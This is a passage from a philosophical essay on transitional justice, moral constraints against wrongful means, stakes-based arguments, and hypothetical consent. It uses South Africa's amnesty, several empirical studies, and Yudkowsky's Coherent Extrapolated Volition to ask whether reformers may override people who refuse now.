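They illustrate this with Latin America, where eight of 19 transitions included human rights trials and seven of those eight countries also had amnesties. Only one country in the region therefore held trials without an amnesty, and one case is hardly enough to show that trials need amnesties to work.

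Kim and Sikkink (2010), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, used data on 100 countries and reached a different conclusion. They measured repression on a scale from 0 to 8 and adjusted for democracy, war, wealth, population and other factors. In the 2009 draft of the article, they estimated that beginning prosecutions lowers a country's score by 0.16 points immediately and by about 0.32 after five years. Going from no prosecutions to 20 years of them would eventually lower the score by 0.78. By comparison, a change from the harshest dictatorship to the fullest democracy lowered it by at most 1.12. Truth commissions also seemed to help, and prosecutions didn't make repression worse even during civil wars.

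Members of both teams later worked together on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues 2019), a study of 111 transitions to democracy between 1970 and 2010. They counted the trials and amnesties in each country instead of recording only whether it had any, and gave more weight to comparisons between countries that started out in similar conditions. Ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points, and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 8 that measures protection from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Amnesties had no reliable effect on these abuses, but each one was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights such as free speech. They found little evidence that prosecutions set off mass violence in the short term.

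The earlier finding about combinations did not hold up. Trials and amnesties were each associated with some benefit, but having both brought no additional benefit, and if anything they interfered slightly with each other. In one model, each amnesty law reduced a prosecution's estimated benefit for protection from violence by about a sixth.

The newest results come from the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database, which covers more than 190 countries from 1970 to 2020. The TJET team writes on Open Global Rights that in 99 countries affected by civil war, holding ten trials could correspond to about a 25% lower probability of renewed war after ten years of peace (for example, 30% instead of 40%). Reparations had a weaker link to lasting peace, while amnesties and truth commissions had none. New democracies that used transitional justice extensively were also much less likely to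 return to autocracy. However, prosecutions were strongly linked to political polarization and to restrictions on civil society organizations.

### What the comparisons cannot show

A government willing to prosecute its generals may already have a weak army and independent judges, either of which could reduce violence even without trials. The researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can only adjust for what they have measured, and nobody has a good measure of how much a president fears the army.

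Comparing trial counts can also mislead when some democracies lasted longer than others. Dancy and Thoms (2025), in *Transitional justice and the problem of democratic decline*, observe that over half of the democracies that emerged from autocracy or experienced civil war in the last half-century have since declined. In a group of 120 such democracies, the 57 that broke down had held about two trials of state agents each, on average, while the 48 that never declined had held about 16. This difference overstates the evidence for trials, because the democracies that broke down had lasted 12 years on average, compared with 26 for the others, and so had less time to hold them. Per year of democracy, the gap shrinks from about seven to one to about three to one, which is still large.

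The categories in the data are necessarily broad. A count of amnesties groups Chile's with South Africa's, although Chile's military rulers gave themselves an amnesty by decree in 1978 and asked for nothing in return, while South Africa required each applicant to explain what he had done. Courts can also change without affecting the count. According to The Loop's *Why transitional justice fails without collapsing*, politicians in Guatemala and Tunisia have kept the courts but gradually turned them to their own purposes.

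National averages may also hide how these measures affect the people they are meant to help. Peters and Esala (2026) report in *Accountability for Atrocities Evidence Brief #6* that studies of whole countries mostly find benefits, but that the evidence about individuals and communities is more mixed. A country could become less violent after a truth commission even if testifying made many witnesses feel worse.

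The averages give a government reason to doubt officers who say that any trial will mean war. They can't establish that South Africa would have been safe without its amnesty in 1994, because an average over a hundred countries is compatible with disaster in one of them. Even a perfect experiment could only measure results. If it showed that each amnesty saves a thousand lives, that would be an excellent reason to grant one, but it wouldn't settle whether Nontsikelelo Biko was still owed anything.

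### What South Africa still owed

South Africa's amnesty was probably justified. The country came close enough to civil war in the early 1990s that the negotiators had good reason to make large concessions to avoid one, and they conceded less than a blanket amnesty would have, because applicants had to tell the truth. But the good outcome justifies only what was needed to achieve it. The victims lost their right to sue so that everyone could have a peaceful transition, and they are owed something for that loss even if the amnesty was permissible, just as a hiker who burns a stranger's furniture to stay alive still owes the stranger for it.

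Mahomed had treated reparations as part of the justification for removing victims' right to sue, but the government paid little of what the commission recommended. The commission had proposed six annual payments of about 17,000 to 23,000 rand to each victim it recognized. In 2003 the government offered each of them a single payment of 30,000 rand, then about $4,000, less than a third of the smallest total proposed. Successful amnesty applicants, by contrast, had been free from the day the committee granted their amnesty.

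The amnesty also didn't protect people who never applied or whom the committee refused. The commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, but only a handful came to trial. Five former policemen had applied for amnesty over Steve Biko's death, claiming that he hit his head in a scuffle. The committee refused them in 1999 because it didn't believe they had told the whole truth. In 2003 the justice ministry announced that it would not prosecute them, citing a lack of evidence. Prosecutors reopened the inquest only in September 2025, 48 years after he died. That year President Cyril Ramaphosa also set up an inquiry into whether earlier governments had blocked the prosecution of such cases.

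If they did, they cannot defend it by pointing to the peaceful transition. By 2003 the new constitution was secure, and nobody had promised the policemen anything, because they had not kept their side of the exchange. Nontsikelelo Biko had still received neither a trial nor a full account of how her husband died.

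## Wrongful means and very large stakes

South Africa's negotiators agreed to leave many murders unpunished for the sake of a peaceful transition. Reformers sometimes consider going further and committing new wrongs themselves. Suppose R's most persuasive opponent in the community of 100 is a schoolteacher whose speeches may keep the community from ever adopting R. Supporters of R who work at the courthouse could plant stolen money in her desk and send her to prison for ten years.

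A moral constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to people, even when crossing it would bring about more good. If there is a constraint against framing innocent people, it would be wrong to frame the teacher even if the benefits of R exceeded the harm to her. If her imprisonment were only a serious harm to be weighed against those benefits, framing her would be permissible whenever the benefits were greater. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed punishing a man known to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many others. This would reduce the total number of rights violations, but on his view officials may not do it, because the constraint applies to their own actions.

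A constraint may still have a limit. Nozick left open whether people may cross one to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

### Means that resemble the end

One view is that the ideal determines which means are permissible. If the intended society is peaceful, honest and democratic, the movement that creates it should be too. Some hold this view for practical reasons, since a movement run by a secret committee may well produce a government run by one. Others think it is wrong to pursue an ideal by means that conflict with it, even if those means would work.

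This would protect the teacher, because R presumably excludes faked evidence. But it would also forbid acts and policies that seem clearly permissible. In October 1943, prisoners at the Nazi death camp Sobibor killed about a dozen SS men, and some 300 prisoners escaped. A peaceful society has no armed uprisings, but that doesn't make theirs wrong. Affirmative action is another example, since a society may need it on the way to an ideal that doesn't include it.

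The philosopher Christine Korsgaard found a way to let an ideal guide people in bad conditions while working on an old problem in Kant. Kant said we must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door asking where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that two of Kant's principles give different answers here. His Formula of Humanity forbids treating people merely as means, which she thinks rules out all deception and coercion. His Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on principles that everyone in our circumstances could act on, and it permits this lie. The murderer has hidden his purpose and assumes that nobody at the house suspects him, so he would believe the answer even if everyone always lied to murderers in this situation.

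Korsgaard proposes that we live by the stricter of two principles in ordinary life. When we are dealing with evil, we may treat the stricter principle as a goal to work toward instead, but we must still obey the less strict one. She compares this to the temporary restrictions on liberty that Rawls allows.

Korsgaard rejects the simpler rule that we may break moral rules whenever the consequences of keeping them would be very bad, because it leaves us to decide how bad is bad enough. And if very bad consequences justify breaking a rule, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones don't. Her own exception depends on how the other person is acting. In the country of large estates, a farmer could lie to the owners' gunmen about the tenant leader hiding in his barn. He could not lie to the retired clerk about what the reform would do to her farm, however useful her vote would be, because she isn't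 threatening or deceiving anyone. Korsgaard says her argument doesn't permit lies or violence against people merely because we think their purposes are bad. The teacher is only making speeches, so her exception doesn't excuse the courthouse workers.

### The spirit and the letter of an ideal

In *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), Tamar Schapiro argues that acts can be right or wrong in themselves and still become corrupted in bad conditions. She distinguishes the letter of honesty, which is intentionally telling the truth, from its spirit, which is acknowledging another person's right to govern himself. The two usually go together, but someone who truthfully tells a murderer where his intended victim is helps him take away her control over her own life.

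Taylor, in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action* (2009), applies this distinction to politics. He argues that reformers may depart from the letter of an ideal but must always respect its spirit. To show why he thinks there can be no exceptions, he imagines that the fastest way to achieve equal opportunity is to publicly execute anyone convicted of racial or sexual discrimination. The executions might achieve it in a few years, while milder methods would take many decades. If respect for the spirit were just one consideration among others, saving enough time could justify the executions.

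Taylor thinks that training, mentoring and scholarships for disadvantaged groups break the letter of a colour-blind rule but fit its spirit, because they prepare people to compete on fair terms. He thinks quotas and bonus points usually violate that spirit, because on Rawls's account a fair distribution of jobs is whatever results from a fair competition, so nobody can know beforehand how many jobs each group should get. He allows rare exceptions, such as a small, temporary quota for women in American firehouses, where two decades of milder measures had failed to end the harassment of women. The quota might bring in enough women for those measures to start working.

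A machine that could work out people's reflective verdicts might also be able to predict who would win a fair competition. The prediction would supply the knowledge Taylor says is missing, but it wouldn't be enough to justify assigning jobs based on it. Rawls says a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out.

Other philosophers who start from Rawls disagree with Taylor about quotas and similar policies. In *Nonideal Justice, Fairness, and Affirmative Action*, Matthew Adams defends policies like those in the United States because they help people exercise their basic liberties, and he denies that they are unfair. It seems people can agree on an ideal but disagree about its spirit. Taylor's formula easily excludes the executions, but it doesn't settle the cases people argue about.

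### Whether the ideal does any of the work

Barrett objects that once we appeal to the spirit of an ideal, we no longer need the ideal itself, because the values behind it explain both what a just society would be like and which means are permissible now. Someone who had never thought about perfect justice could see that executing a person for discrimination is wrong because the punishment is far too severe. Likewise, the courthouse workers don't need a report about R to know that they shouldn't frame the teacher.

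Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, defends a more specific use for the ideal. In a fully just society where everyone complied, everyone would have the same basic rights and liberties and a fair chance at good positions. Moen argues that if someone today has no more than this and isn't denying it to others, it would be unfair to take any of it away, even to help people who have less. But institutions may restrict people who use their liberties to deprive others of theirs. For example, they may temporarily stop newspapers from declaring a defendant guilty if a fair trial requires it, because in a just society nobody would endanger the trial.

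On this view, the government could disarm landowners who used rifles to keep tenants from voting. The teacher would keep her freedom to speak against R, since she would have that freedom in a just society too. But the rule gives less guidance about the clerk's savings because, as Moen points out, Rawls's ideal doesn't specify how much money each person would have.

Moen also accepts that the rule has exceptions. He discusses Elizabeth Ashford's example of two boats that come upon a group of people struggling in the water. Each boat carries enough life jackets for everyone, and each one's fair share is to save half. If one boat leaves, the other should surely save them all, although this is more than its fair share. In *Three Roles of Ideal Theory* (2022), Moen treats fairness as one consideration among several and leaves its weight open. He also warns, in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*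 (2022), that trying to build institutions on the ideal could have bad effects and might even undermine fairness.

This is a good answer to people who say that ideal theory is useless, but a weaker one to Barrett, because a list of basic rights might serve the same purpose without a description of a society in which everyone respects them.

The ideal might instead affect how much force reformers may use. Rawls suggests that people in a nearly just society should keep to nonviolent disobedience, while more radical resistance may be permissible in a very unjust one. If injustice is distance from the ideal, we would need to know the ideal to know how much force is permissible. Barrett tests this by comparing two cases. Suppose we find out that some of the large estates are secretly keeping slaves. We might then be justified in using force we had thought wrong. Now suppose we learn nothing new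 about the estates but adopt a more demanding ideal, in which people's prospects would depend only on their choices and not on their natural talents. Our society is now further from the ideal than we thought, but it would be strange to conclude that we may use more violence.

Barrett's test seems right to me as a test of whether the quality of the ideal matters on its own. For computed ideals, it implies that even if a true report showed that R was much better than anyone had imagined, that would not by itself permit anyone to use more force.

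### The argument from stakes

Someone might still say that things are different when the endpoint is good enough. The argument for framing the teacher would then go like this:

1. The endpoint is enormously valuable.
2. Moral constraints give way when enough is at stake.
3. Framing the teacher would make the community more likely to reach the endpoint.
4. So R's supporters may frame her.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines a related argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. In a 2019 paper, they argued that in many decisions the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future, because so many people may live then. We might still not be obliged to choose that option, since it might violate a constraint or demand more of us than morality requires. Their stakes-sensitivity argument was meant to show that we ought to do whatever is best when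 the stakes are high, because constraints and personal prerogatives, they said, then tend to be insignificant in comparison.

Greaves and MacAskill were mainly interested in how people should use their money and time, and a 2021 version of their paper limits the argument to decisions that involve no serious constraints. But someone who dropped that limit could use the original principle, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, to defend framing the teacher.

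The principle is plausible because most of us make exceptions when the stakes are high. People who would never frame her to get a new library might be less sure if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war. But there we are imagining that framing her would certainly prevent the war, whereas in the argument above it only makes R more likely. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a small chance of something enormously valuable can be valuable enough to override a constraint.

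### Small benefits and one person's grave claim

Mogensen argues that the Stakes Principle is false, using an example from T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. To rescue him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers there are. But each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers, letting the match continue would be worth more than ending Jones's pain. If we may still rescue him, we aren't always required to do what is best when a great deal of value is at stake.

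We could reply that rescuing Jones is always the better outcome, so the example involves no conflict between what is best and what is right. Mogensen answers with a series of comparisons. Saving a large group from pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than saving Jones. Saving a much larger group from pain slightly milder than that would be better still. After enough steps, we reach a huge group whose only misfortune is missing part of a match. If each outcome is better than the one before, the last must be better than rescuing Jones.

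Mogensen denies that the same series shows we ought to leave him there, because "ought" isn't transitive in the way that "better" is. We ought to turn a runaway train away from five people even if it will kill a woman on another track. We also ought to let it kill the five rather than push her in front of it and leave her with a life barely worth living. But if we could only either turn the train and kill her or push her and leave her alive with those injuries, it would be false that we ought to turn it, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

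How much this helps the teacher depends on what R offers. If R would give a trillion people slightly nicer parks, they are like the football viewers, and their benefits may never justify ten years of false imprisonment. But if R would save them from slavery, each of them has at least as strong a claim as she does.

The small probability might weaken their claims. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the view that a very small chance of a great benefit is only a trivial benefit to the person who has that chance. On that view, the teacher's claim could outweigh a tiny chance of freedom for each of a trillion people. But we shouldn't ignore small chances altogether. A safety rule that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of ten million people will save about 100 lives, and those lives matter even though nobody knows whose they are.

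The two cases differ because the ten million people face mostly separate risks, so the safety rule will almost certainly save somebody. If framing the teacher adds one chance in ten million of reaching R, it will almost certainly help nobody, because R would benefit either everyone or no one. We can therefore support the rule without accepting that a large enough future justifies framing her.

Mogensen also draws on the non-identity problem. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when people have children, so they change who is born. If the community never reaches R, most of the people living there in 300 years would not have existed under R. They can't complain that leaving the teacher alone made them worse off. Mogensen thinks this makes it plausible that we might not be obliged to bring about a future even if it would be far better. This is not decisive, because many philosophers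 believe we can wrong future people even when our actions caused them to exist. But the teacher clearly would have a complaint against the people who framed her.

### What happens to a threshold when the future is vast

Many people who believe in constraints think these have thresholds, levels of stakes above which violating a constraint becomes permissible. Even a very high threshold can offer almost no protection.

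Suppose it is permissible to kill an innocent person only if doing so would save at least a million lives, and that this number rises in proportion to the number of people killed. Suppose also that R is an arrangement for the whole world, and that reaching it would be as valuable as saving 10 trillion lives because so many generations would live under it. If we multiply this value by the probability, we may kill one person for any increase in the probability of R of at least 1 in 10 million. The smallest increase that would permit each killing is:

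| People killed | R is worth 10 trillion lives | R is worth 10 quadrillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Nobody could measure most of these probabilities or tell, for example, whether a murder would make R more likely by 1 in 10 million or less likely by the same amount. R's opponents could also use the table. If they believed some other arrangement was worth 10 trillion lives, the same rule would permit them to kill R's supporters.

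A defender of constraints could give up thresholds and say that we must never kill an innocent person. This avoids the problem, but it means that killing one would be wrong even if it were certain to save a billion people.

A more moderate reply is that a threshold applies only to averting a disaster, not to obtaining something better, so the prospect of missing a wonderful future would not meet it. Rawls's exception for supreme emergencies has this form. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it stood alone against Nazi Germany, because a Nazi victory would have been an immense evil. He thought the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 clearly came too late to qualify.

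However, almost any missed opportunity can look like a disaster to someone who compares it with the ideal. The defender could answer that in a disaster, people must lose, or already lack, things like their lives and freedom. If people are enslaved under the present institutions, that is already a disaster and may justify force, but only the force necessary to free them, whatever further benefits R might bring.

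Another reply is to set a separate minimum for the probability, for example by permitting someone to cross a constraint only if doing so has at least an even chance of averting the disaster. That would rule out acting on any of the probabilities in the table, however large the future is. But suppose there are 100 acts, each with one victim and an independent 1% chance of averting the same disaster. Each act falls below the minimum, but together they have about a 63% chance of success. The defender should probably assess them as a single plan, provided that all 100 victims count against it.

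The last two replies work best together. Both leave hard cases, and an even chance is a fairly arbitrary threshold. Still, an imprecise limit seems much better than a precise one that permits murder for a 1 in 10 million chance.

People who permissibly cross a constraint may still owe their victim something, as the hiker did for the furniture, and they may also have wronged her. Tessman (2010), in *Idealizing Morality*, argues that a moral requirement doesn't always disappear when a stronger one overrides it. Her example is a woman who stays with a violent partner because she has no money of her own, and so fails to protect her child. Staying may be the best choice she has, but she has still failed the child, perhaps in a way she can never repair. If officials framed the teacher to prevent a nuclear war, they would also have failed her, and they would owe her a quick release and a public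 admission that she was innocent, as well as money.

### Who estimates the probabilities

The people who say that framing the teacher would help want R and would like to be rid of her. Even if they are sincere, they may pay more attention to the votes she would win than to what would happen if the plot were discovered.

Suppose the chance of reaching R is now 50%. Framing her would raise it to 60% if the plot stayed secret but lower it to 20% if people found out. The plotters put the risk of discovery at 10%, so they expect the chance of reaching R to rise to 56%. If the risk is really 30%, the chance of reaching R falls to 48%. They would break even at a 25% risk, so fairly ordinary overconfidence is enough to make the crime harm their own cause.

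The plotters could correct some of their errors by asking an impartial person to check the estimate, but they can't do that without revealing the plot. A government that wants to postpone an election can at least defend its predictions in public. The plotters' forecast would also be much less reliable if R were still decades away.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) thought this kind of reasoning had contributed to some of the worst crimes in history. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blamed much of the killing done for great ideals on the belief that human problems have a final solution. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that this belief is dangerous because any sacrifice would seem justified if it could make humanity just, happy and creative for ever. There would be "no limit to the number of eggs that should be broken" for such an omelette, a faith he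 attributed to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao.

Berlin's main objection was that no such solution is possible, even in principle. Good things conflict, as liberty does with equality and justice with mercy, so no society can have all of them in full. This also casts doubt on the claim that R is enormously valuable. A report that people would choose R after reflection doesn't show that R is perfect, or even much better than the alternatives. They might choose it as a tolerable compromise, or because it is slightly better than what they have now.

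Berlin also took up a point from Alexander Herzen, the writer who was troubled by earlier generations' sacrifices for later ones: we can be certain of the sacrifice but not of the ideal. People keep breaking eggs until it becomes a habit, but the omelette never appears. Berlin still accepted that coercion may be justified when people's situation is desperate enough and really requires it, but he thought it a cruel mockery to slaughter people for distant goals.

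## People who refuse now but would agree after reflection

Forcing R on people seems easier to defend if they would accept it after more thought. Suppose the schoolteacher is one of the 25 present dissenters, and R's supporters no longer plan to frame her but now want her orchard. R puts all the community's fruit trees under a common trust, and every household has to hand over its trees in the first year. She has read the proposal, listened to the arguments and said no. According to the report, which we still assume is true, she would say yes after idealized reflection.

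R's supporters might treat this as evidence that R is good for her. They might treat it as a substitute for her consent, which would let the trust have the orchard as if she had signed it over. Or they might treat it as authority to compel her, which would let officials take the orchard by force.

Her agreement after reflection is some evidence that R is good for her, but perhaps less than it seems. She might accept R because it is fairer to families with no trees, even though she expects it to leave her worse off. Her agreement would then be evidence that R is right, but not that it is good for her.

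Even excellent evidence about what is good for someone is not a substitute for their consent. If an accountant is certain that a client would be better off without her car, he still may not sell it without her consent. If she agrees to the sale, he may sell it even at a poor price.

Consent doesn't always give others the authority to compel, either. A man who agrees to go running with a friend every morning has not agreed that the friend may drag him out of bed. Governments also make people pay taxes without their consent, so the case for compulsion has to rest at least partly on something else. David Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* distinguishes a state's authority, its power to create duties by issuing commands, from its legitimacy, the permissibility of issuing and enforcing them. The teacher might have a duty to hand over her trees even though nobody may take them from her.

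### Consent that nobody gave

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. The best-known objection to relying on it is one the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made against Rawls in the 1970s. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if anyone had asked. On Tuesday he finds out what it is worth. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

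R's supporters could reply that this man would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the teacher would agree because she knew more. But hypothetical agreement isn't binding just because it would be better informed. A woman who walks past a rare book on a market stall might have paid £50 for it if she had known what it was, but the stallholder still can't send her the book and bill her for it.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why this objection seems so strong. Consent is a power, which has no effect until someone uses it. He compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't quench anyone's thirst. He also describes a second objection, that the teacher would have reasons for accepting R after reflection, perhaps that R would feed families who now go hungry. Those reasons already count in favour of R, and it is hard to see what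 her imagined agreement adds.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin grants that it can be justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as justice or public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. The coercer need only claim that they would not resist if they were rational and understood their interests as he does. But he may also claim that they are already aiming at the goal, because a "real" self inside them wills what their everyday self resists. He can then bully or torture them and describe the result as their own free choice. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were something he is not, "or at least not yet", as what he actually chooses.

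The present dissenters do not yet agree. Even if they would agree after reflection, that does not answer Berlin, because he was attacking the inference from such facts to the conclusion that people have already willed what they are forced to accept. The conclusion also matters in practice. Officials who admit that they are coercing the teacher have to justify it, give her a hearing and pay her for the trees. If they believe she has already willed it, they will see no need to justify anything or compensate her. They might even record 85 people in favour of R, when 60 are in favour and 40 are against.

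### An unconscious patient and a patient who says no

Hypothetical consent does seem to matter in hospitals. An unconscious woman arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent, but most people think they may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would agree if she were awake. Enoch compares her with another unconscious woman, a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments rule out a transfusion. Neither has consented, and we can assume that both would benefit equally from surviving. Treating the two women still seems morally different, and it is hard to describe the difference without mentioning what each would have said.

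This gives Enoch an answer to the objection that only the underlying reasons matter. The first woman might want the blood because she fears death, because her family needs her or because she has a philosophy paper to finish. The doctors don't need to know which, because what matters to them is that she would agree.

Enoch thinks this answer works well when we ask what someone would want if she were awake or better informed. It may work less well when we ask what she would want if she were rational, because then we are already asking which reasons are good. Idealized reflection involves both full information and better reasoning. If the teacher would accept R only because she reasoned better, the quality of the reasons probably matters more than the fact that she would agree.

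Enoch also imagines a man who would refuse the transfusion because he is afraid of needles. The man would like to be rid of his fear, whereas the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith. Treating him goes against a wish, but Enoch calls treating her an assault on her self. Even if full rationality would rid the man of his fear and the woman of her religion, so that neither would refuse, Enoch thinks this difference would remain.

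One of the 25 might accept R by getting over his dislike of the man who leads the campaign for it. Another might accept it only because reflection would destroy the faith she has built her life on. Someone computing an ideal could correctly predict that both would accept R, but forcing it on her now would be a much graver wrong than forcing it on him.

Enoch explains these judgements by distinguishing two things people value when they value autonomy. Nonalienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. Sovereignty is having the final say over certain matters, however trivial. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but once he has heard her concerns and insisted, the decision is his. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the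 concern for nonalienation but never the one for sovereignty. If he has decided to have the salt, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

An unconscious patient has made no decision, so doctors can respect her only by following her commitments as well as they can. To treat a competent patient who has refused, they would have to override her decision. In 2002 the English High Court heard the case of Ms B, a woman paralysed from the neck down who wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. One argument against her was that she couldn't make an informed choice until she had experienced rehabilitation. The judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, found that she was competent and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Rehabilitation might have changed her mind, but that possibility didn't give the hospital permission to keep treating her.

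R's supporters might say that an uninformed refusal doesn't deserve this respect. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor denies that ignorance or false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous. If he is right, the 25 refusals are fully the dissenters' own, even though more information would change them.

Another of Enoch's examples seems to help R's supporters, but their case differs from it in two ways. In the example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. He and the only bystander share no language, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. The bystander may surely hold him back, even though he is struggling, but this only delays his decision until he knows about the danger. R's supporters have years to talk to the teacher, and taking her orchard makes the decision for her instead of delaying it.

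Enoch thinks sovereignty matters a great deal in politics because people care about who gets to decide. He calls it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce someone in a real political dispute and insist that her liberty is intact because she would accept the policy under suitable conditions. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in an arrangement's favour, but a dictatorship could do this and still be a dictatorship.

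### When it would be wrong to refuse

David Estlund asks what people would be morally required to consent to, rather than what they would actually consent to. Most people accept that consent can be void, for example if someone obtained it by threats. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) argues that a refusal can be void too. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse, so Estlund thinks that refusing wouldn't free Joe from her authority. Joe has the same duty to obey her as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

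Perhaps Joe ought to help only because the attendant is telling him to do the right things. *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (Maring 2017) opens with a similar emergency and rejects theories on which a leader can gain authority without anyone's agreement. Estlund answers this kind of objection with a case in which the attendant sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for fresh water first. If Joe's only duty were to do the right thing, he could ignore her. Estlund thinks Joe should fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high, because she is in charge. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation may be that rescues go badly when people stop to argue about small mistakes.

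Normative consent helps R's supporters less than it might seem to, because the report doesn't show that the teacher's refusal is wrong. A man might decide after reflection to give a kidney to a stranger, but he does nothing wrong if he keeps it. If there were a famine and the teacher's were the only fruit for miles, refusing would probably be wrong. But the reason would be the famine, and it would apply equally to people who would never accept R.

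A wrongful refusal can also keep its force. If a friend has often lent you his car and you refuse to lend him yours when you don't need it, you are behaving badly, but he still may not take it. A refusal of sex also stands, even if it is wrong. But Estlund thinks that a flatmate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. He isn't sure when a wrongful refusal loses its force, but he points out that when a refusal of authority is void, the person gains a duty, and nobody gains permission to interfere with her or her property.

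In *Normative Consent and Authority*, a later chapter, Estlund admits he has yet to explain why a wrongful refusal doesn't block a duty to pay heavy taxes but does make a gentle touch impermissible. He also sets aside whether anyone may collect the taxes by force. So even if his theory is correct, the teacher could have a duty to hand over her orchard without anyone being permitted to seize it. Edmundson (2011) doubts that the theory can establish even that duty, and argues that no consent theory can show that citizens have a duty to obey the state.

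The chapter also describes two ways to work out what someone would consent to. Suppose surgeons can stop a disease by removing the fingers of an unconscious saxophonist's left hand. They could instead save his fingers, but then he would never sing again. They should try to find out what he cares about, because what he would consent to depends on his actual attitudes. In Rawls's original position, by contrast, the theorist supplies the people's aims, so their choice reveals little about what any real person wants.

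Like the surgeons' inquiry, idealized reflection starts from the teacher's own values. But each correction replaces something she now thinks, and after enough of them the result may depend more on the designers' idea of good reasoning than on her.

### What CEV would do with a refusal

Yudkowsky introduces CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Someone who knew this could tell him, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B or secretly move the diamond to box A. All four options get Fred his diamond or give him a good chance of it, but only the first two leave the choice to him.

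Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far we can rely on an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need extended education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. There may be only a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
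- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Fred might not want the banana if he got it, but complain if he didn't.

The 25 present dissenters could need to change by very different amounts before accepting R. Perhaps 10 would accept it after an afternoon's explanation and 12 after several years of study, while the other 3 would have to change so much that they wouldn't recognize themselves. Supporters could talk to the first 10, which would give R 70 actual supporters instead of 60. For the other 15, a prediction that they would agree is a much weaker guide to what they want now.

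Yudkowsky holds that if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", other people must accept his decision, with exceptions such as parents and children. His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks an enormously powerful machine, which he compares to a genie, calls for different precautions. If Fred orders a genie to stop warning him and grant a wish that will kill him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

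A machine might avoid both of the human failings Yudkowsky mentions, but there are other reasons to respect a refusal. Even if Enoch's daughter were right about the salt and had no wish to run his life, the decision would still be his. And reading a machine's report doesn't make the officials who want the teacher's orchard like genies. They still want R, and they may enjoy telling her what to do.

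Yudkowsky originally proposed that CEV should need more agreement to steer humanity toward a specific future than to prevent one. Distance, spread and muddle would also weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing something. He imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. By this standard, the agreement of 85 people after reflection might be enough to stop someone from felling the orchards but not enough to impose R, which is a specific arrangement. He gives no figures for how much agreement each would need.

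But later in the same essay he demoted these rules, because he had come to think that requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. The rules could still appear in the initial design if they didn't have this effect, but he now saw them mainly as suggestions for a pleasant world to live in. A defender of CEV therefore can't promise present dissenters that a higher bar for steering will protect them.

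A procedure like CEV might also be unable to identify these people. Yudkowsky thinks it may be possible to predict a population's wishes much more reliably than any individual's. For example, we might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Similarly, a report might show that 85 members of the community would choose R without showing which ones. Of the 40 people who now refuse, 25 would change their minds, so a reformer who told any one of them "you would agree if you thought about it" would have a 62.5% chance of being right. Even a defender of hypothetical consent should want stronger evidence before taking someone's orchard.

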